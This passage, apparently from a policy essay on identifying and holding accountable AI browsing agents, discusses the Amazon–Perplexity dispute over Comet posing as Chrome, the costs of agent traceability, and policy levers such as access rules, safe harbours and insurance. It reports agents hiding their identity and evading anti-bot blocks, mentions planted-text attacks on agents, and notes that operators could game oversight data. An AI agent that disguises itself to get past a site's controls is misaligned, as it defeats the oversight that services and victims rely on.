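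Perplexity's dispute with Amazon illustrates this incentive. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's Assistant. SCC Online (2026) treats this decision as central to the dispute.

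In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Since Amazon had already refused permission, identifying the agents would have made them easier to block without benefiting Perplexity.

Perplexity defended its position on principle. Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser* quotes its claim that an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and that companies may not discriminate against users because of the AI they choose. This argument is about what websites would do with the information, though it doesn't prove that Perplexity withheld the string to avoid a block. Staufer and colleagues also cite Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to evade blocks. Another developer in the Index, Browser Use, openly advertises that its agent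 can get past anti-bot systems.

There is a reasonable defence of copying Chrome's user-agent string. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so Brave and Vivaldi often use Chrome's string too. The post also objects to letting a site dictate its visitors' software, since a site could use the same power against people with ad blockers. This defence is persuasive for ordinary browsers but weaker for an agent that can be turned against its user by planted text, because the shop then has a security reason to know an agent is present.

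Even after the August 2026 ruling, contract law gives operators a reason not to hide their agents. Ropes & Gray points to LinkedIn's case against hiQ, which scraped public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn did poorly on its hacking claim in the Ninth Circuit, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

Anonymous credentials could make identification less risky. Under the IETF draft on anonymous bot authentication, a bot reveals to a website only that it belongs to an authorised group, such as bots whose operators have agreed to behave well. A shop could still turn away the whole group, but it couldn't single out a rival's agent.

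### Why operators undersupply remediation

A complaints desk mainly helps people who aren't the operator's customers. Making agents traceable also makes the operator easier to sue.

Suppose an operator's agents cause 100 incidents a year, each costing an outsider $1,000. Checks costing $20,000 would prevent half of them. If the agents are anonymous, victims find the operator and recover their losses in 5% of cases. If the agents sign their requests and the operator keeps good logs, victims succeed in 60%.

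| Each year | Anonymous, no checks | Traceable, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders before compensation | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Compensation the operator pays | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $0 | $20,000 |
| Operator's total cost | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Losses that victims still bear | $95,000 | $20,000 |

Traceability makes operators more careful. If checks cost $20,000 and would save an anonymous operator only $2,500 in compensation, it skips them. A traceable operator would save $30,000, so it makes the checks.

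Society gains $30,000 a year from traceability, because total costs fall from $100,000 to $70,000. But the operator is $45,000 worse off, so it will prefer to stay anonymous unless identification brings in at least that much extra business. Its *k* therefore includes the cost of being held responsible as well as the cost of the engineering.

Operators have reasons to keep some evidence. Chan and colleagues note that an oversight layer could record a user's explicit approval of an action that harmed someone. Such a record helps the operator shift blame to the user, so operators will probably preserve approvals more carefully than records of their own software's errors. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 18 had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting security flaws. These programmes help developers fix their products but aren't designed to compensate people an agent has harmed.

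### Levers for adoption

Governments, buyers and intermediaries can change these incentives in several ways:

| Lever | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better access or lower fees for identified agents | Makes signing worth more | Small developers can't qualify, or services favour their own agents |
| Procurement rules | Make identification and logs a condition of a large contract | Vendors build a compliant version for that buyer and leave the public version unchanged |
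| Liability safe harbours | Reduce the legal cost of being traceable | Operators do the minimum, and victims lose compensation |
| Insurance | Rewards safer operators with lower premiums | Insurers lack data on losses, and reckless operators go without cover |
| Legal mandates | Remove the need to wait for others | Bad actors ignore them, while honest small developers pay to comply |

Controlling access is the most direct way for a service to encourage adoption, because it can apply the same rule to every request without first proving that anyone caused harm. Losing access can also work as a penalty. Akamai warns that legitimate agents without proper authentication may be grouped with malicious bots. Prosopo (2026), which also sells bot detection, expects signatures to cover large, reputable operators, because they lose customers when they are blocked. A blocked scammer can move to another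 site, so services still need to look for suspicious behaviour.

Cloudflare's signed-agent programme could already shut out small developers. It requires a minimum volume of traffic and removes agents whose traffic goes quiet, as Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* points out. A new developer may therefore need access to attract users and users to get access. Intermediaries could avoid this by giving every valid signer a modest allowance and raising it as the agent builds a good record.

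Penalties for hiding deter operators less when victims rarely find them. In the example above, an anonymous operator pays for only 5% of the harm. A court would have to award more than ten times each victim's loss before that operator preferred to be traceable. An access advantage for traceable operators worth $45,000 a year would have the same effect without relying on such awards.

A safe harbour could also narrow the gap by limiting damages for operators that sign requests, preserve logs and answer complaints promptly. It should protect them only from extra penalties, such as punitive damages. If it excused them from compensating victims as well, traceability would lose much of its purpose, and operators would have less reason to pay for the checks.

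Chan and colleagues suggest that oversight layers could supply some of the data insurers lack, because these layers show which agents' actions people reject most often. Insurers would need the records in a comparable form, and an operator could make its figures look better by asking for fewer approvals. An insurer could require prompt incident reports as a condition of cover, but an operator that expects reports to raise its premiums still has a reason to report as little as possible.

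A mandate can move everyone past the threshold together, though coverage can remain incomplete for years, as it has under the caller-ID rules for US phone companies. A mandate may also protect only some of those who deal with agents. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This could help a person who is arguing with an agent on GitHub, but it doesn't require the agent to identify itself to a booking site's server. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could become part of such duties.

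Legislators could start with operators that serve many users and with consequential actions, such as purchases and account changes. That would cover much of the potential harm while sparing hobbyists whose agents only read public pages. Operators near the size limit would have a reason to stay below it or split their business, so the law would need to count related companies together.
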